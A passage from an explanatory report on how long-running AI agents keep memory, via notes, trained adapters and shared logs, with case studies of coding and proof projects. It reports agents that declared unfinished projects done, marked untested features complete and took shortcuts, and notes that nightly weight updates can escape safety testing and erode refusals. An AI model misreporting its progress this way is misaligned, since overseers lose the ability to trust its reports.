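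The agent can ask for up to eight examples and give up to eight wrong answers, and each costs one point. A puzzle it never solves costs all 16. After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze whatever the agent has learned and give it 100 new grids with familiar rules and 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. They compare its average cost, $U$, with the cost $U_0$ for the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

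$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

If the wiped agent uses eight points and the learner six, the learner has saved 25%. Savings on familiar rules show that the agent remembers them, and savings on unfamiliar ones show that it has become better at solving puzzles.

Ordinary harnesses did badly even at memory. In 40 of the 154 cases where a rule returned, the harness showed GLM-5.3 Flash the rule it had stored. The model solved every puzzle in those cases and spent 10.6% of the possible points. In the other 114, it spent 23.7%, about as much as with no notes. When Lenton and colleagues told the model to save a tested program for every rule and reuse it, its saving on familiar rules rose from 12% to 74%. The model could take useful notes, but neither it nor the harness did so without explicit instructions.

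For weight training, Lenton and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights. As Qwen played, the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash generated its own reply to each situation, and the researchers trained an adapter to imitate those replies. GLM also wrote notes for a copy of Qwen without this training.

| What Qwen kept from the 200 puzzles | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unfamiliar rules |
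|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| All the examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| The teacher's notes, with instructions for using them | 34% | −5% |
| All the teacher's files, in every prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% |

Qwen did as well on familiar rules with text as with trained weights once the harness put all 71 of the teacher's files in the prompt, so that Qwen didn't have to search. But only the trained weights helped measurably with unfamiliar rules. The teacher also wrote Qwen a letter meant to give the most useful advice for future puzzles, and it didn't help with unfamiliar rules either. This is the closest thing yet to an experimental test of Patel's saxophone argument.

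### How much of the gain was skill?

Training with one user raised Qwen's success rate on unfamiliar puzzles from about 19% to 49%. Lorica reports a larger rise, from about 18% to 62%, for an adapter that learned from two users' puzzles at once.

Not all of this 30-point gain came from better puzzle-solving. Untrained Qwen solved about 31% of the puzzles without the harness, but fewer with it. It handled the harness poorly, often giving up because it failed to write its action in a readable form. So about 12 of the 30 points only brought Qwen back to what it could do without the harness. The remaining 18 or so suggest that it also got better at the puzzles.

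The comparison also favoured weights because the adapter learned from many demonstrations, while the files held only a small amount of written advice. The adapter trained on about 21,000 of the teacher's replies, or 21.3 million tokens, which would fill Qwen's context window 162 times. The teacher's files totalled about 89,000 tokens. A model with a much larger window might learn some of the same skill from the demonstrations themselves.

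Lenton and colleagues also tried training Qwen without demonstrations, by rewarding it for the puzzles it won. It soon stopped improving because it won too few. An agent that is already the best available has no stronger teacher, so it would have to learn from its own successes and failures, as Sutton wants, and this experiment doesn't show that it can.

The stronger model's results support Amodei's side. GLM-5.3 Flash solved about 94% of the unfamiliar puzzles with its memory wiped, nearly twice as many as Qwen solved after training. Its notes gave it a small but measurable saving of about 8% on unfamiliar rules. For these puzzles, starting with a better model was far more useful than teaching a weaker one on the job. A company's private codebase is different because no public model has trained on it, but much of the skill of maintaining software is the same everywhere.

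### One set of weights for each user

An agent that learns on the job by changing its weights needs its own copy of them, or it has to share what it learns with other customers. Providers now run one model for all their customers, which lets a chip process many requests together. A separate copy of a very large model for each customer would be extremely expensive.

Adapters make this more manageable. Lenton and colleagues ran one server that held the base model and every adapter, and selected each adapter by name. An adapter with a sixteenth as many weights as a nine-billion-weight model takes up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing one for each of a million customers would take about 1.1 petabytes, and more for a larger model. A company could easily store one adapter for its own agent, but notes take up thousands of times less space.

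Training the adapter for one user also took 263 hours of GPU time and cost $1,182, plus $71 for the teacher's replies. Most of that was wasted, since only 25 of the 177 training rounds changed the adapter. A business might well pay this for an agent that works for a month, but it would be a lot for someone with a $20 subscription.

Sharing an adapter among users spreads its cost and can improve the result. The saving on unfamiliar puzzles rose from 29% with one user to 40% with two. With four users it was 39%, but it reached 46% when Lenton and colleagues trained a new adapter on all the data at once. Software has this advantage over human employees because every copy can learn from what happened to any of them. But an adapter that learns from several customers could also reveal one customer's information to another. The puzzles contained no private data, so the study couldn't measure this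 risk.

### Taking back a lesson

A bad lesson is harder to remove from weights than from notes. Suppose that in week one the longer timeout makes the login test pass, and the codebase agent updates its weights that evening, before the build hangs. It has now learned that the fix works, and it may also have become more willing to raise other timeouts.

Lenton and colleagues kept every version of their adapter, so they could restore the model to any earlier point. But if the maintainers discover the mistake in week four, restoring the week-one version also discards the good lessons from the three weeks since. They could instead retrain the original model without the bad example, if they still have the full record of what the agent learned from. So an agent that learns by changing its weights has as much reason to keep a complete log as one that doesn't.

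Forgetting was less of a problem in this experiment. The adapter trained on all earlier puzzles each time, and Lenton and colleagues found no measurable loss on the ones it had practised least recently. However, they tested only these 200 puzzles, which is a short history for a long-running agent. Training on the entire history would also take longer every week as the history grew.

### Safety tests of a model that has changed

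Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before they release it. If its weights then change every night, the results apply only to the model as it was on the first day. If a million users each have their own adapter, hardly anyone is using the model that was tested. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023.

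Notes change behaviour too, but people can read them, and clearing them restores the model that the developer tested. Weights are safer in one respect, which Chen's experiments on compaction illustrate, because summarising the context can't delete norms that the model learned in training. Further training might still wear them away.

Forrester (2026), in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, raises a more mundane problem with Google's method. Users can now look up the date a model's training data ends. If a model periodically adds knowledge to its weights, that date keeps moving on a schedule users can't see.

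A provider could limit these risks by updating rarely, rerunning its tests before deploying each new version, and publishing the date of each update. Nijkamp and colleagues similarly suggest placing any learned component behind the checks that a harness already makes. The training data would come from their agents' records, which include a review outcome for each piece of work. An agent that updated its weights once a week would still need notes on everything it had learned since the last update.

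## What have long-running agents in use shown?

Agents with fixed weights have worked on single projects for days and weeks. Most repeatedly started with an empty context and read the files that earlier sessions had left. Developers' reports show that this simple form of memory can be enough for a large software project. They provide much less evidence about whether it was necessary, because hardly anyone repeated a project without it.

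Few developers state the size of their agents' context windows, so the fourth column of the table instead shows what happened to the contents of each window.

| Project | Running time | Agents | Context window | Memory outside it | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web apps, Anthropic (November 2025) | Many sessions | One at a time | Emptied for each session | Feature list, progress file, git | Working apps | Initial request |
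| Internal tests, OpenAI (November 2025) | Over 24 hours | One | Compacted when nearly full | Not described | Success, without details | Not described |
| Web browser, Cursor (January 2026) | Nearly a week | Hundreds | Fresh start each cycle | Codebase, tasks from planners | Over a million lines, buggy | Designed roles and prompts |
| Code migration, Cursor (January 2026) | Over three weeks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Passed automatic checks | Careful review still needed |
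| C compiler, Anthropic (February 2026) | Two weeks | 16 | Emptied for each session | Git, READMEs, progress files | Compiles Linux, with gaps | Wrote tests, changed the harness |
| Game maker, Anthropic (March 2026) | About 6 hours | Three | Compacted | Shared files | Playable, with faults | Tuned the evaluator |
| Cosmology program, Anthropic (March 2026) | A few days | Mainly one | Not stated | Plan and changelog | Within 1% of the reference | Occasional steering |
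| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic (September 2026) | 11 days | Dozens | Not stated | Shared task list | Complete, computer-checked proof | Limited guidance |
| Shooter game, Harness-of-Harness (September 2026) | Several days | Not stated | Not stated | Versioned project histories | Playable game | None reported |
| lasteverLM, one developer (October 2026) | 78 hours | Seven | Separate sessions | Not stated | Application built | 20–24 hours of work |
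| Eight repositories, one developer (December 2026) | Five months | Scheduled sessions | New session five times a day | Issues, pull requests | Steady code changes | Reviews and merges everything |

### Long runs, short sessions

These projects ran for weeks or months, but the work was split into much shorter pieces. Carlini's compiler project used sixteen agents for two weeks, which is at most about 5,400 hours of work, spread over nearly 2,000 sessions. The average session therefore lasted at most 2.7 hours. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a Mac mini that starts a new Claude Code session five times a day, or roughly 750 sessions in five months. According to AI Council's *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026), the system built by Factory, a company that sells coding agents, splits a project into features and gives each to a worker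 with a clean context. These examples fit Cotra's suspicion that many long projects are collections of shorter tasks.

OpenAI's coding agent is a partial exception. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, compacting its history whenever it approached the context limit. At the 156,000 tokens an hour estimated earlier, it would have produced 3.7 million tokens in 24 hours, enough to fill GPT-5's 400,000-token window about nine times. That agrees with OpenAI's statement that the model can work over "millions of tokens".

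But OpenAI shared no details of these tasks, as The Decoder noted, so outsiders can't tell what the summaries kept or lost. OpenAI says compaction lets the model finish tasks that would previously have failed because they exceeded the context window. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran all its published evaluations with compaction on, so there are no results without it for comparison.

### What a success can establish

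If agents built a compiler using progress files, the files were sufficient for that model and project. Finding out whether they were necessary would mean repeating the project without them, which is expensive when one run costs $20,000. Companies also choose which runs to publish, and many sell the tools they describe. ZenML includes this caution in its summary of Anthropic's 2025 harness.

Some successes may also be failures that nobody has noticed. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, thinks this explains many reports of agents writing complex software for days without help. Gorman, who trains software developers, points to mutation testing, in which a programmer inserts faults to see whether the tests catch them. Gorman says these checks usually reveal a high chance that the code is broken without its owner knowing.

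How far this objection applies depends on how thoroughly the result was checked. The proof assistant Lean checked every step of the Fermat proof. Carlini's compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build Linux. Cursor's browser was much less successful, since Fortune (2026) found it buggy, incomplete and far from ready for production.

One of the few comparisons is in *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026), which describes a framework that runs existing coding agents in loops of planning, coding and testing and keeps versioned histories of the project. On three software benchmarks, with three combinations of model and harness, the framework beat the same harnesses running alone by 52% on average after three loops. But it changes planning, testing and memory together, and three loops probably use more tokens than one run, so the result doesn't show how much the histories contributed.

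Developers have little reason to exaggerate what went wrong, so their reports of failures and repairs are often more informative than the finished products.

### Handing work to the next session

Anthropic designed its 2025 harness around three such failures. Its agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving undocumented code behind. Agents in later sessions saw that much of the work was finished and declared the whole project done. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. The undocumented code and the premature declarations are both failures to pass the state of the work from one session to the next.

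The harness passed on a list of more than 200 features, each marked as passing or not, which also preserved the goal. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, explain that Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. A startup script kept a small piece of skill as code, so each session didn't have to work out how to launch the application. Past attempts were recorded only if an agent happened to mention them in the progress file or a commit message.

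A detailed plan can also preserve mistakes. Wilson said the first session's agent could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to carry out its bad design decisions. Anthropic's later planner describes the product only in general terms and leaves the technical choices to the agents that build it.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Carlini's compiler project used even simpler memory. Every new session received the same prompt, so each agent got the goal word for word. The code was in git, and agents kept READMEs and progress files up to date because a new session would otherwise spend a long time working out the state of the project. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

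The worst problems had little to do with forgetting. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and leaving each agent a different set in which to look for faults. Towards the end, agents also kept breaking old features when they added new ones. A better record of why the code was written as it was might have helped, but Carlini responded with automatic tests and stricter rules for accepting changes. This still happened often afterwards, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

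Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 could build a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, while Opus 4.6 built one that could compile Linux. This suggests that the model mattered a great deal, although the harness may also have changed between attempts.

The agents also had more help than the phrase "without human intervention" suggests. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the phrase with "Almost". Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and feedback that the agents relied on. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

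### Hundreds of agents and one browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first asked a single agent to build a web browser. The task overwhelmed it, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor then let many agents coordinate through one shared file, where each agent claimed a task and recorded its progress.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents that had to lock a shared file before changing it. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's sixteen agents also used locks, but each task had its own file, so they rarely had to wait for each other. Both groups of agents had a shared external memory, and how they wrote to it probably explains much of the difference in how well it worked.

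Removing the locks helped Cursor's agents less than expected. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the whole. Cursor solved most of this by dividing the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, workers complete them, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle starts fresh. The codebase preserves most of the state of the work, and the planners recover it by rereading the code. Lin doesn't describe any record of failed attempts.

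The choice of model affected how well agents kept to their goal. Lin found that GPT-5.2 drifted less over long runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Cursor still needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision. Some of the history in the context hindered these agents, as it did the agents that Froger and colleagues tested in long sessions.

### A lab notebook for one agent

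A team of agents is less useful when every part of a program depends on the others. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, used mainly one agent, running on Opus 4.6, to write a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. A small error in how the program models the early universe shifts all its later results.

The agent's goal was in an instruction file that Claude Code keeps in the context, and it included a target of agreeing with an established program to within 0.1%. A changelog tracked the state of the work and recorded, for later sessions, which approaches had failed and why. A typical entry might record that the agent had tried one method of solving the equations, found it unsuitable and switched to another. The codebase agent needs this kind of entry for its longer database timeout.

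After a few days, the program agreed with the established one to within 1%, though it was not accurate enough in some situations. A changelog would not have prevented the agent's main mistakes. For a while it tested the program with only one set of physical parameters, and it spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Mishra-Sharma followed the work on a phone and could redirect the agent at any time.

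### Thirty thousand lemmas

The strongest case for external memory comes from Claude's translation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. 张 (2026), in *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, reports that dozens of agents worked in parallel, some defining concepts and others proving lemmas (smaller theorems). At first they lost track of what other agents had finished, proved the same things again and sometimes stopped cooperating. The team then gave them Prove2Me, a tool that kept a live list of finished and open tasks and helped them reuse existing results.

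After 11 days, the agents had proved about 30,000 lemmas in 13 million lines of code. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the human guidance as limited. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had expected a project of this kind to take ten years, but the two efforts aren't strictly comparable because he was formalising a more modern proof than the one Claude used (Xena, *FLT*, 2026).

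A larger context window would have been a poor substitute for the list. At ten tokens per line, the finished code comes to about 130 million tokens. The lemma statements alone, at 100 tokens each, would fill a million-token window three times. Even with a larger window, software would still have to add what other agents had just proved.

This is a before-and-after comparison within one project, so other improvements may have contributed. Agents also used the list to see what to do next, so it served as a coordination tool as much as a memory. Still, this project probably needed a shared record, and any long project with many agents is likely to need one.

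### What people carried forward

The agents in these projects kept good records of goals and finished work, and some kept records of failed attempts, but most of the lasting improvement in skill came from people. Carlini watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Anthropic's engineers read the logs of an agent that checked other agents' work, looked for places where its judgement differed from theirs, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, the agent was much better at checking work, although its weights hadn't changed.

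That is evidence for Lambert's argument, against Patel, that instructions can hold some skill. But a person worked out what the instructions should contain. Anthropic is trying to give agents part of that job through dreaming, its offline review of past sessions. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers decide how much control to keep over dreaming.

Holloran's setup shows how much a person can contribute even to an agent that runs unattended. It is also the case most like that of an agent maintaining a codebase for a month. The agents fix failing builds, update libraries and add features Holloran requested the night before. Requests and unfinished work carry over as issues and pull requests, and Holloran reviews every change before merging it. If an agent raised a database timeout for the second time, Holloran might remember the build that hung, so the run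 can't show whether the agents would have remembered it on their own.

Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, counted the human time involved, which is easy to overlook in such reports. Seven agents built an application in 78 hours, and Zehentleitner worked for 20 to 24 of those hours, or more than a quarter of the time. Zehentleitner has also published a tool that stores the reasons for engineering decisions next to the code. Patel had been frustrated by losing this information.

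### Agents outside coding

Coding may be unusually easy for an agent without built-in memory, because programmers keep detailed records anyway. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claude a messier task, running a small shop in its office for about a month. The agent could save notes, since the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, but it lost money. It once announced that it would stop giving out discount codes, then offered discounts again within days. Either it forgot the decision or it gave in to customers who asked, and better notes would have helped only if it forgot.

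Osmani says the shop did better in a second phase. By then Anthropic had given it both newer models and better tools for tracking customers and stock, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the records.

In the AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, models from several companies each use a computer and pursue shared goals, such as raising money for charity. These agents also depend on written memory, but the models and goals keep changing, so it is hard to tell whether any progress comes from how they remember. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse could provide far more evidence because they serve many people over long periods, but their developers have published little about how their memory works.

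### One prompt, two runs

In March 2026, Anthropic described a comparison between a single agent and a larger harness. Both ran on Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games. In the larger harness, a planner expanded the request into 16 features, a builder wrote the code, and an evaluator used the program in a browser as a customer would. The agents communicated through files. The larger harness took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

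The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The larger harness produced playable games, though a wall that players couldn't jump over blocked one level. Anthropic credits the evaluator with keeping the program in line with the plan. Before any coding started, the builder and the evaluator had agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

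The broken controls came from a fault in the code that the single agent never caught, so this comparison supports planning and checking more than memory. It also covers only one run of each kind, and the engineer who designed the harness judged the results by trying them out.

### What developers removed and what they kept

Memory software may be a temporary workaround if developers keep discarding it as models improve. Anthropic and Cursor have both discarded parts of their harnesses.

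| Part of the harness | What happened to it | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying the context between sessions | Anthropic removed it | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Building one feature at a time in sprints | Anthropic removed it | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Checking after every sprint | Anthropic moved the checks to the end of the build | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Planner, evaluator and shared files | Anthropic kept them | Claude Opus 4.6 |
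| Separate agent for quality and conflicts | Cursor removed it | Several |
| Periodic fresh starts | Cursor kept them | Several |

Anthropic had added the context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as its context window filled up. Compaction didn't fix this because the agent still continued from its old history, but starting again with an empty context and a good handover note fixed it. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush, and the resets became what Anthropic later called "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson date the change to Opus 4.6 instead. By either account, Anthropic stopped needing the resets within about five months of Sonnet 4.5's release.

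Anthropic removed the sprints next, because Opus 4.6 could work on a music program for over two hours without having the work divided up for it. A larger context window may have helped. At 156,000 tokens an hour, two hours of work produce about 312,000 tokens, which would overflow Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window but fit in the million-token window that Opus 4.6 offered in beta. Anthropic doesn't report which window the builder had, so its success could be due to better planning, a larger window or both.

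These changes support the view that some memory design is temporary, but only for runs of a few hours. Cursor's agents worked for a week or more and still needed fresh starts. When Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness radically, the results got worse, and it couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered. It then removed one part at a time, which is a better method, but it published no scores for the intermediate versions.

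Most of the things Anthropic removed were rules about how the model should work, such as when to start afresh and how much to build at once. Martin has had a similar experience with rules about what to remember. Agents did worse when developers set the categories of memory in advance than when the agents could organise a general-purpose store themselves.

The stores have become more elaborate. According to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026), Anthropic began with text files that its software loaded at the start of each session. It now offers the shared, versioned store described earlier, with access permissions. Anthropic sells this service, so the added features aren't independent evidence that agents need them. But companies with many agents working at once need some way to control who can read and change their records.

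Anthropic expects the complete log of each session to outlast any particular harness. It says it can't predict how future models will use their history, so it stores everything and lets each harness select what to load.

The log also protects against crashes. Anthropic's first design stored the session in the same container (an isolated environment on a server) as the harness, the software that runs the agent, so when the container failed, the session was lost. Now a new harness can read the log and continue from the last recorded event. Larger context windows won't replace the log, because after a crash the software has to rebuild the context from a copy stored somewhere else.
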